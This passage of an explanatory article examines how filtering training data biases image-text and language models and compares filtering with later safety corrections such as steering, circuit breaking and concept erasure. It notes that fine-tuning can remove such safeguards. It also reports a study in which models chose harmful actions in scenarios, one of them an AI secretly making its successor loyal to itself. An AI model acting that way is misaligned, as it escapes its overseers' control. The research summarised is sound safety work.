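where e is the explicit share of the group's pictures, r is the filter's recall and f is its false-positive rate. In this invented example, recall is 90% for everyone, and the figure for women comes before the figure for men:

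| Women / men | More explicit pictures of women | More mistakes about women |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit share | 10% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| False-positive rate | 2% / 2% | 9% / 2% |
| Share removed | 10.8% / 3.8% | 10.6% / 3.8% |
| Harmless pictures removed per 1,000 | 18 / 20 | 88 / 20 |

The filter removes similar numbers of pictures in the two cases, but they need different remedies. In the right-hand column, a better classifier could keep about 70 more harmless pictures of women per 1,000. In the left-hand column, even a perfect classifier would remove five times as many pictures of women as of men.

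### Women in OpenAI's filtered data

In 2022, OpenAI compared GLIDE models it had trained with and without the DALL·E 2 filters. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more images of men than of women, while the filtered model generated images of men almost exclusively.

The filters use only the pictures, but every picture has a caption, so the company could compare how often certain words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

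If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%. That small shift can hardly explain the missing female chief executives by itself. The filters may have removed pictures of women in offices at a higher than average rate, or the model may have exaggerated the imbalance. OpenAI didn't report how many pictures it generated, so the word counts are better evidence than the results of the prompt.

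### Giving the surviving pictures more weight

OpenAI kept its filters and changed how much each remaining picture counted in training. Its example is a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. If each remaining dog picture counts twice in training, cats and dogs again have equal influence.

In a real dataset nobody knows in advance which kinds of picture are the "dogs". OpenAI therefore drew equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each came from. The weight of a picture x is

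w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

To see why this works, let u(x) be how common a kind of picture is in the unfiltered data and v(x) how common it is in the filtered data. Since the classifier sees equal numbers from both,

P(unfiltered | x) = u(x) / (u(x) + v(x))

P(filtered | x) = v(x) / (u(x) + v(x))

Each picture's weight is w(x) = u(x) / v(x), where u(x) is its probability in the unfiltered data and v(x) is its probability in the filtered data. Multiplying the filtered data by this weight restores the original mix, because v(x) × w(x) = u(x). Dogs get a weight of (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5 and cats get (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat. If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

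The classifier must not be too accurate. If it learned the filter's exact rule, it would classify every remaining picture as having passed the filter and give them all the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model so that it could distinguish broad categories such as "dog" but not the particular dogs the filter had removed.

After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had shown the problem. One of the words "man" and "woman" ended up 1% below its original frequency and the other 1% above. It is unclear which is which, because OpenAI's post swaps the two words' earlier figures when it gives the result.

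Reweighting can't bring back what the filter removed. If no photograph of a woman breastfeeding survives, giving more weight to portraits of women won't teach the model what breastfeeding looks like. The method also aims only to restore the unfiltered mix, in which most chief executives were already men. Large weights may also make the model more likely to copy training images, since a weight of 4 has roughly the effect of showing the model a picture four times. OpenAI found in the same project that the training images its models copied all had many near-duplicates in the data.

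### What the CLIP filter removes

OpenAI's safety filters removed about 5% of its data, whereas the standard CLIP filter removes 70% of CommonPool. In a 2024 audit, Hong and colleagues applied that filter to the smallest version of CommonPool and kept the 3.84 million highest-scoring of its 12.8 million image-text pairs. CommonPool doesn't record who is in a picture, so they inferred it from caption words, face-analysis software, and each pair's language and website.

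Among captions with identity words, those with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed filtering much less often than the rest. Captions that mentioned a woman passed 61% of the time, about twice the rate for the whole dataset, perhaps because captions that mention a person are more likely to describe the picture.

The filter also changed how often certain words appeared together. Captions with "career" or "technology" passed more often when they also had a word for men, and captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they had a word for women. These stereotypes are therefore more common in the filtered training data than in the raw data.

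Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's Rekognition software on 100,000 images and analysed the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Among people the software judged to be under 20, images of girls and women passed the filter more often than images of boys and men. Above that age the pattern reversed, and images of older women had especially low pass rates.

Pictures that a second method associated with Black people passed the filter most often, followed by those associated with Latino, White and Asian people. White people made up 67% of the sample, so race did not follow the pattern of the scarcest groups losing the most. The pass rate was 35% for Black men and 29% for Black women.

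The effect on languages was larger. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample, and 48% of them passed the filter. Since 30% of all pairs pass, English must make up about 0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30 = 57% of the filtered data, and other languages must pass only about 20% of the time on average. This is expected, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. Websites from non-Western countries also had lower pass rates. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap shrank and some non-Western sources did well, but many still had low pass rates.

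None of this proves that CLIP scores a picture lower because it shows an older woman. Such pictures may come from websites with poor alt-text, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could test this by giving CLIP many pictures of younger and older women with equally accurate captions. If the scores were equal, the dataset's builder could write better captions for the low-scoring pictures instead of discarding them.

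### Explicit sites that pass both filters

CommonPool's builders had already run their safety filters, so Hong and colleagues could check what passed both those filters and the CLIP filter. They used the internet company Cloudflare's website categories to classify about 400,000 pairs. Of these, 4,104 came from sites in a "not safe for work" group, which covers violence and extremism as well as pornography. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of them, or 25%, not far below its average rate.

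The researchers then read the captions from these sites and found 211 that were sexually explicit. Eleven of them passed the CLIP filter, so the filter removed most of the explicit captions, although it was not designed to.

In the full CommonPool, these rates would mean roughly 6.8 million explicit captions before CLIP filtering and 350,000 after it. Hong and colleagues put the second number between 250,000 and 450,000, but that range is too narrow for a count of 11, which by ordinary statistics could mean anything from under 200,000 to over 600,000. The true total is probably higher still, because they read only English captions from websites that Cloudflare had placed in this group and did not look at the pictures.

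### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues call it exclusion amplification when a filter removes proportionally more of a group that is already scarce in the raw data. Rekognition counted 42.1% more male than female images before CLIP filtering and 63.9% more afterwards.

The two pass rates follow from these figures. For every 100 female images there were 142.1 male ones before filtering and 163.9 afterwards, so

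male pass rate / female pass rate = 1.639 / 1.421 = 1.153

The reported male rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than the female rate. Since this gap is 15.3% of the female rate, the female rate must be about 25% (3.8 / 0.153) and the male rate about 29%.

Women's share of the images fell from 41% to 38%, a less dramatic change than the jump from 42.1% to 63.9% suggests. A second labelling method, which compared each face's CLIP embedding with portraits of people who had stated their own gender, found a smaller gap in pass rates, 24.9% against 27.6%. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in 40.

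Small losses could add up if developers filter repeatedly. If a new CLIP model trained on the filtered data favoured men to the same degree, using it to filter the next dataset would increase the male surplus from 64% to 89%. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a method in which a model repeatedly selects its own training data, and warns that such a model tends to choose examples that confirm what it has already learned. The method mixes in other data to prevent this, and the paper also suggests filtering some groups less strictly than others.

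### The word list behind C4

Researchers had found similar effects in text before anyone audited the CLIP filter. C4 is a large dataset of English text from Common Crawl. Its builders deleted every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally used to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what this had removed.

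"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" examined 100,000 documents that a word blocklist had removed from the C4 dataset and sorted them into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law or politics. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that a language model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English.

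The model learned these dialects from tweets, so its labels for whole web pages are rough. The dialects were also scarce before the word list was applied, so the list worsened a large existing imbalance. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished dataset and, judging by the removal rates, only about 0.11% before the list was applied.

Dodge and colleagues also read samples of deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive, including some about same-sex marriage. Most of the rest was the kind of material the builders wanted to remove. Both causes of filter-induced bias were therefore present, and a better filter could have corrected only the mistaken removal of inoffensive documents.

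### English-only data and cultural knowledge

Many builders of image-text datasets keep only English captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this filter with CLIP-style models trained on 10 billion examples each. One set learned only from pairs with English captions, a second from pairs in all languages, and a third from the same pairs as the second, with the captions machine-translated into English.

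| Accuracy | English only | All languages | All, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption of a COCO photo | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

An English-only model misidentified Iran's Milad Tower as Toronto's CN Tower. On Dollar Street, a test that uses photographs of everyday objects from homes with known incomes, English-only models recognised 29.9% of objects in the poorest homes and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. The gap was 27.4 points for models trained on translated worldwide data.

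English-only filtering does well on ImageNet and COCO, so a developer who looks only at those benchmarks would miss its weaker landmark recognition. Pouget and colleagues found a compromise in training on translated worldwide data first and English data last. A model that spent the last sixth of its training on English pairs matched the English-only score on ImageNet and recognised 45.9% of the landmarks, keeping a little over a third of the landmark gain from worldwide data.

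They also argue that a model trained first on English can't fully catch up later. Their landmark results make this less clear, because a model that spent the last third of its training on worldwide data reached 49.2%, almost the same as one trained on it throughout. Its ImageNet score fell to 68.4%.

CLIP filtering does similar harm even within English data. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared training on 5 billion English pairs selected by a CLIP filter with training on 5 billion random ones. At the end of training, the average error on standard, mostly Western tests was 22.1% with the filter and 23.2% without it, but the error on tests of cultural diversity was 55.0% with the filter and 49.5% without it.

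Most of that rise comes from tests in which the model has to work out where a photograph was taken. Errors rose by about 9 points on these tests, compared with about 2 on tests of recognising objects and landmarks. The filter therefore removed much of the information that distinguishes one country's kitchens or streets from another's, but did less damage to the model's ability to recognise the objects themselves.

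On one measure, however, CLIP filtering reduced bias towards men. Wang and colleagues measured each model's bias towards the label "male" over "female" for random ImageNet pictures, where zero means no bias. The bias was 31.0 without CLIP filtering and 14.1 with it. It was also 7 to 22 points lower with filtering at every earlier stage of training they report. A filter that keeps fewer pictures of women may not make a model more biased towards men on every measure.

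### Adding languages back

Wang and colleagues also tried to correct the balance of languages in an unfiltered dataset of 100 billion pairs. Seven languages, including Swahili, Filipino and Hindi, together made up only 0.8% of the dataset. The researchers sampled these languages more often, so that each made up 1% of the training data.

| Error rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the Swahili caption | 79.5% | 65.8% |
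| Finding the Filipino caption | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| Finding the Hindi caption | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Finding the Japanese caption | 45.0% | 46.7% |
| ImageNet | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Recognising pet breeds | 9.5% | 11.2% |

This approach was of limited help for Maori, which made up 0.001% of the data, or about a million pairs. The researchers had to increase its share about a thousandfold, and the model's error rate in finding the right picture for a Maori caption still fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%.

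A larger model doesn't solve the problem either. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* reports a 2026 experiment on how well multilingual CLIP models connect words with parts of a picture. With a larger model, the scores rose by 0.033 for Arabic and 0.039 for Chinese, but fell by 0.056 for Basque and 0.076 for Luxembourgish, probably because the training data contained very little text in those two languages.

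Developers can also write separate filtering rules for each language. *Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this because no method existed for selecting image-text pairs from the non-English web. It matches captions against lists of concepts in more than 300 languages and limits how many pairs each common concept may contribute. Each language has its own limit, because one chosen for English would be too high to have much effect in a language with fewer pairs.

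For text, *ÜberWeb* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports that methods tailored to each of 13 languages gave relative gains of up to 16.9% over unfiltered data. Better English data also improved results in 12 of 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average, and better data in other languages improved English by 1.2%. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in these results. If they also hold for images, the conflict between English and other languages may come partly from poor data rather than from a limit on what one model can learn.

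### Balancing men and women

Reweighting to the original mix leaves the web's own bias in place. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, instead removed pairs until gender no longer predicted occupation. Their algorithm gives each pair a probability q of staying in the dataset, and chooses these probabilities so that two averages over the whole dataset are close to zero:

average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

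average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

For a single group and occupation, s is 1 if the pair shows a woman and 0 if it shows a man, π is the desired share of women, and y is 1 if the pair mentions the occupation. The first condition corrects representation bias, and adding the second corrects association bias.

In one version of the invented dataset of bicycle company portraits, 90 of 500 men and 10 of 500 women are mechanics. To balance it fully at π = 0.5, the company has to discard 80 male mechanics and 80 women who are not mechanics, which leaves 10 mechanics among the 420 people in each group. The company loses 16% of its pictures, and female mechanics are still rare.

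Alabdulmohsin and colleagues lost about 10% of their data. To measure the result, they showed a model one random picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. For the most biased occupation in one set of faces, the model went from choosing one gender 69% of the time to choosing it 65% of the time, which reduced the gap between the genders from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points.

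Balancing initially made models better at classifying objects but worse at matching photographs with captions. The algorithm had removed many pictures of people, who are rare in ImageNet but appear in over 40% of COCO's examples. With a newer model design and data already filtered for quality, balancing slightly improved both abilities, raising ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%.

Using balanced data for only the last tenth of training was enough to change a model's general preference for "man" or "woman", but the model's associations between gender and occupation depended on how much of the training used balanced data. The researchers also tried removing links between gender and related objects such as computers and briefcases. This reduced the general preference further but made the occupational bias worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.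 They conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough by itself.

### Whether "quality" is a value judgement

Dataset builders usually describe CLIP filtering as a way to keep high-quality data. Hong and colleagues argue that quality is not inherent in the data and that every filter encodes an "ideology" of what is worth keeping. Stock-photo sites, whose captions tend to list what is in the picture, have the highest pass rates under the CLIP filter. A family photograph captioned "Our last summer together" would probably fail. This selection is reasonable for teaching a model to name objects, but it is poorly suited to teaching a model how families live.

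Research on other kinds of data supports part of this argument. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) finds that a leading text filter probably favours prose for reading comprehension over computer code, so adding separately selected code gave better models. *FineVision* (2025) reports that simple quality ratings from a prompted model were not good filters for image-and-text data, and that training on everything worked best. In these cases, "quality" meant whatever the filter's makers had tuned or prompted it to find.

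Filters that raise test scores may also strengthen bias. Ghate and colleagues compared CLIP models and found the highest bias scores in those whose training data was filtered by a neural network trained for that purpose. But models trained on DataComp's filtered selection had slightly lower bias scores than those trained on versions of CommonPool, so more filtering doesn't always mean more bias.

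A dataset builder could reply that a filter has to optimise something measurable. Nobody can train on everything, a program can't rank billions of image-text pairs by "fairness" until someone defines it, and test accuracy at least lets outsiders check the result. Unfiltered data is biased too, because it favours whoever publishes the most pictures.

Builders do need a measure, but that doesn't establish which one they should use. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the CLIP filter raised scores on Western tests by 1.1 points and lowered scores on cultural tests by 5.5. A builder who prefers the filter must therefore consider a one-point gain on the Western tests worth a loss of about five points on the cultural ones. Earlier in training, after 5 billion examples, the loss was about 1.6 points for each point gained.

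Developers can also measure pass rates for different groups. Hong and colleagues calculated many of theirs from samples of 100,000 pairs using existing software, so a large developer could easily publish such figures next to its accuracy scores. The figures would be only as accurate as the software's guesses about people's gender, age and race.

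## Removing data before training or correcting the model afterwards

Developers who dislike how filters change a dataset can train on nearly all the data and correct the model afterwards. People on both sides of this choice talk about a model's "values", which can mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of a model's "values"

A model's default output is what it produces when nobody asks for anything sensitive, such as the person it draws for "a nurse". Its capability is what it can produce for someone who tries, such as a pornographic picture. Its judgement is which pictures or texts it labels acceptable. Language models can have all three. Image generators have only the first two because they don't label anything, and CLIP has only judgement because it doesn't generate anything.

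Filtering training data can change how a model responds to some prompts while barely affecting its responses to others. When Friedrich and colleagues removed unsafe images from an image generator's training data, the generator produced fewer unsafe images for adversarial prompts, but its responses to harmless prompts hardly changed.

Filtering toxic text out of the training data can also make a model worse at recognising it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently selected text. They tried five thresholds for filtering toxic text with Perspective API, a classifier that detects profanity, insults and threats. The models trained with the strictest filters wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it, even though the researchers trained every model further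 on labelled examples before testing this. The models best at recognising toxic text were trained with an "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

The strictest toxicity filter kept 61% of the dataset and lowered the average score on unrelated question-answering tests by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that having less data may explain the drop, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that kept only 46% raised the average by 0.7%. Some of the toxic text must have been useful. Books, for example, scored unusually high for quality and also for profanity and sexual content.

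Filtering unsafe images out of the training data probably also makes a model worse at recognizing them. Many NSFW classifiers work from CLIP embeddings, and a CLIP model trained on few unsafe pictures has had little chance to learn what distinguishes them. But Longpre and colleagues tested writing and recognition in the same model. An image generator and the classifier that checks its pictures are usually separate, so a developer can filter the data for only one of them.

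### Whether people can elicit what a model never learned

The argument for filtering training data has three premises: a model can't easily be made to produce what it never learned, corrections made after training are shallow, and filtering takes few resources. Most of the evidence from controlled experiments comes from language models.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used relatively harmless knowledge as a substitute for the dangerous kind. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A keyword list picked out about 8% of the documents. One version of the filter removed them all, and another used a classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training.

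On a test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they showed no clear loss of general knowledge. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards had.

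O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not much for anyone who already has the equipment. They think the main obstacle may be finding good data, since the biology texts they used belong to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make. Pornography is free and plentiful, so this obstacle would be far lower, and their result probably overstates how long a filtered image generator would remain unable to produce it.

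Filtering also didn't stop models from using information that a user supplied. On 1,000 questions about the biology that the filter targeted, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. An image editor that accepts users' photographs has a similar weakness, because a photograph can supply what the training data lacked.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They removed medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, either by dropping whole documents or by hiding only the medical words and phrases. Hiding words left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For dropping documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Hiding words slightly reduced the model's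 knowledge of biology, which is closely related to medicine, but not its knowledge of other subjects.

The nearest equivalent for images would be to blur part of a picture and keep the rest, as CommonPool's download program does with faces. Blurring a nude figure, for instance, would preserve the room around it, but the model would also learn from the blur.

Filtering training data works well against knowledge but seems not to work well against what O'Brien and colleagues call propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They suspect this is because medicine and weapons biology consist of precise facts, most of which appear in a small share of documents, while a model can put together an insult from words it has seen in innocent sentences. When they examined another group's models, the ones trained on data filtered for harmful text did not consistently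 resist tampering better than those trained on unfiltered data.

The same distinction could explain why filtering reduced nudity more clearly than hate in the pictures Friedrich and colleagues generated, though their data contained very few hateful images. Even for nudity, filtering may not be enough, because a generator can combine elements of harmless pictures into something absent from its training data.

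### Whether later corrections are shallow

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering training data with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful text. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more harmful knowledge than before. A customer who trains a model further on their own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident.

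Circuit breaking made models worse at using forbidden information that appeared in the prompt, which filtering could not do. Models with both defences resisted most attacks better than models with only one, but none of the models withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

Filtering can be fragile too. Extra training on only a few thousand safe pictures made Friedrich and colleagues' clean generator less safe. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model regained facts, but a generator can become less safe without learning anything new about unsafe content.

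A more basic objection is that filtering may make later corrections work less well. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained a language model with about a billion parameters on C4, the filtered web dataset, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the forum's share of the training text from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, training each version twice. They then applied several corrections and scored the models' answers to 3,000 prompts for toxicity, from 0 to 100:

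| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on both C4 and forum text was initially more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, but it was less toxic after every correction. When forum text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the C4-only model.

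Steering means finding a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic text from harmless text, then pushing those numbers the other way while the model writes. Li and colleagues think it works better when the model has a distinct direction for toxicity. They measure how entangled a feature i is with the others by

E(i) = largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other features j

where each v is the direction for one feature and has length 1. Suppose toxicity has the direction (1, 0) and medical vocabulary has (0.8, 0.6). Their product is 0.8, so pushing against toxicity also disturbs medical vocabulary. If medical vocabulary had the direction (0, 1), the product would be zero and the push would leave it alone. In a tiny model with only four internal dimensions, the researchers found that a rare feature became less entangled as they added more examples of it.

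Strong steering also damaged ordinary writing, especially in the model trained on forum text. But medium steering of that model did slightly less damage than strong steering of the C4 model and left less than half as much toxicity. The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, adversarial prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the forum-trained model and 46% against the C4 model. With 200 prompts, that gap could be due to chance.

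Image generators have a comparable method called negative prompting, which steers each step of noise removal away from a description of unwanted content. This works only if the generator has learned what the unwanted content looks like. Training on some nudity might therefore make a generator easier to steer away from it, but Li and colleagues tested only text.

Their method also suits a company that runs its own model better than one that publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the steering and get the more toxic model.

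### What filtering costs

Running a filter takes little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% as much as training did. LAION gave every image in LAION-5B an NSFW score before releasing the dataset, although Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, call filtering at that scale computationally infeasible.

The approach is expensive because it requires training a new model on the filtered data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips to train each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining*. Filtering adds little expense for a developer who is training a new model anyway. A developer who finds a fault in a finished model would have to pay for the whole training run again, whereas correcting the existing model may take a few days.

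An assessment of filtering should also count the images removed by mistake, such as pictures of women and of people in less-photographed places. OpenAI accepted such mistakes because it could restore the images later, but that is a good reason only if the developer actually restores them.

### Adding and rewriting data

Developers can also influence a model by adding examples of the behavior they want to its training data. Tice and colleagues studied how text about AI affects the choices that a language model predicts an AI assistant would make. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in risky situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

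The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful action. In one, an AI system designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The added documents covered the same situations as the first set of scenarios but not the second. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any later correction:

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | New scenarios |
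|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text, and the effect extended to scenarios that the documents had not covered. Bad examples had a much weaker effect than may appear from the table. With two options, random guessing gives 50%. A score of 51% therefore shows no preference for harmful actions, and the 45% scored by the model trained on ordinary text shows only a slight preference for acceptable ones.

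All four models then had the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one, which fits Li and colleagues' finding about forum text. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so a developer wouldn't have to retrain the model from scratch. Scores on general tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

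These results come from fairly small models making choices in written scenarios, with one training run per version. They are weak evidence of what an AI system would do with real tools and a long task. Image generators also have no obvious counterpart to a prediction about how an AI assistant behaves. The broader idea could apply to association bias, since a developer can add pictures of female mechanics instead of deleting pictures of male ones. It is less promising for pornography, because adding pictures doesn't remove a generator's ability to draw naked bodies.

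Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tried rewriting harmful text. They trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on safe text. For the others, they added harmful passages that another model had rewritten to explain the danger or turned into a request and a refusal. They introduced these passages from the start, or after 20% or 60% of the training.

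The model that saw only safe text was the most likely to complete harmful requests. Introducing the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of training gave the safest results with ordinary text generation. Introducing it from the start worked better with a method that checks for unsafe continuations as the model writes. The models' average scores on general tests ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that had the rewritten material from the start scored highest. The researchers sampled answers five times but apparently did not repeat the training, so the ranking of the start times is less certain than the poor result for safe text alone.

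For image-text pairs, this method applies to the captions. If a photograph of a woman at a bus stop is captioned with a sexual insult, a program could replace the insult with a description of the scene and keep the picture in the dataset. Rewriting the caption doesn't help when an explicit photograph already has an accurate one, because the sensitive content is in the image.

### Safety-tuned encoders

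Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts, and some models that describe pictures use its image encoder. Changing CLIP can therefore change what these models produce without retraining them. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) introduced an encoder tuned for this purpose, which Friedrich and colleagues later used to reduce their generator's unsafe output.

Each training example contains a safe picture, its caption, and an unsafe version of each. A language model writes the unsafe captions and an image generator makes the unsafe pictures. Training moves the embedding of each unsafe item towards that of its safe counterpart, while a second part of the training is meant to keep safe embeddings where they were. An image generator that uses these embeddings then receives a prompt for a violent scene as an embedding closer to that of a peaceful one.

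Yousaf and colleagues noticed that many of the partners fit badly. In one set, the safe counterpart of a caption about a gun on a table beside a child was about a cake beside some fruit. SafeR-CLIP instead looks through all the safe captions for the closest one, such as a child sitting at a table with food. It also changes the penalty. For an unsafe picture, one part of this is

penalty = log(1 + exp(a − b))

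where a is the picture's similarity to its unsafe caption and b is its similarity to the safe one. If a is 0.30 and b is 0.10, the penalty is 0.80. If training reverses the two similarities, it falls to 0.60. Safe-CLIP's version also pushes the picture away from every other safe caption in the batch, including some that would have suited it.

The researchers tested both encoders and, as a control, a CLIP model with further training on the safe pairs alone:

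| | Original CLIP | Safe pairs only | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on 11 image classification tests | 74.3% | 67.3% | 52.2% | 60.2% |
| Unsafe score of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures | 37.1 | 34.4 | 16.1 | 16.0 |
| Unsafe captions written for nude photographs | 75.5% | 66.8% | 31.5% | 25.4% |

Both encoders more than halved the unsafe score but lost a lot of accuracy. The control suggests that making the encoders safer caused only part of this loss. Further training on the small set of safe pairs alone lowered accuracy by 7 points, about half of SafeR-CLIP's total loss of 14.1. A larger and more varied training set might recover some of the lost accuracy.

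Some ways of steering the generator reduced unsafe output more than changing its encoder to SafeR-CLIP. Negative prompting with the original CLIP gave an unsafe score of 12.3, and adding SafeR-CLIP lowered it only to 11.9. A similar steering method gave 12.1 at its strong setting, but its medium (17.4) and weak (23.7) settings were both worse than SafeR-CLIP alone. Adding SafeR-CLIP to the weak setting lowered the score to 13.9.

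The caption figures mean something different, because LLaVA, the model that wrote the captions, was describing real photographs that had not changed. If far fewer of its captions mention anything unsafe, many must leave out or misdescribe what is in the picture. That may be acceptable in a public chatbot, but it would mislead a moderator, or a blind person who wants to know what someone has sent them.

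Yousaf and colleagues also compared the corrected encoders with a CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered selection from CommonPool. They gave each model nude photographs and a mixture of safe and unsafe captions. The original CLIP matched the photographs with unsafe captions 94.1% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the model trained on filtered data and 10.7% for the corrected encoder SafeR-CLIP. By this measure, later correction works much better than filtering, but correctly recognizing nudity counts as a failure. The unsafe captions in the test also come from the collection that the corrected encoders learned from, which gives those encoders an advantage.

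### Removing a concept from the weights

Other methods change the image generator itself. Erased Stable Diffusion, which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, uses what the model knows about a concept to suppress it. A frozen copy of the generator estimates the noise in a picture once without a prompt (n) and once with the concept's name (c). Training then moves the generator's own estimate for that name towards

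target = n − η × (c − n)

where η sets the strength. If n is 0.5 and c is 0.7 at some point in the picture, and η is 1, the target is 0.3. The name now pushes the picture away from the concept by as much as it used to push towards it. Another method, SalUn, changes only the parameters that matter most to the concept.

These methods don't require a new dataset of billions of pictures, and a developer can apply them to one concept at a time. But the developer has to name or illustrate the concept, so a generator that no longer responds to "nudity" may still respond to a description that avoids the word.

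Rathi and Radford measured how long such changes last, though for text. They used RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished language model, which trains the model to turn its internal representation of a topic into noise. At first RMU suppressed medical knowledge much more strongly than filtering did. But with the largest models, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much training text after hiding medical words during pretraining as it did after RMU. After dropping medical documents, it took only 1.5 times as much, so this cruder filter was barely more durable than RMU. Concept removal in image generators is also reversible if the weights are public, because further training can bring the concept back.

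### When each approach is stronger

For models with public weights, the case for filtering the training data is stronger than the case for correcting the model afterwards. Users control how they run the model, so they can skip negative prompts and output checks, and replace a safety-tuned encoder with the original. If the data was filtered, they have to supply the missing material themselves. This makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it, and it is a smaller obstacle for pornography than for rare scientific knowledge. A later correction is still worth adding, since many users will never try to remove it.

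A company that keeps its model's weights private can rely more on corrections after training. It can check every request and picture, and change a rule the same day if it blocks too many breastfeeding photographs. It can also train on a more varied dataset, because users can't reach the uncorrected model. Filtering the training data is still useful as a backup for whatever the checks miss.

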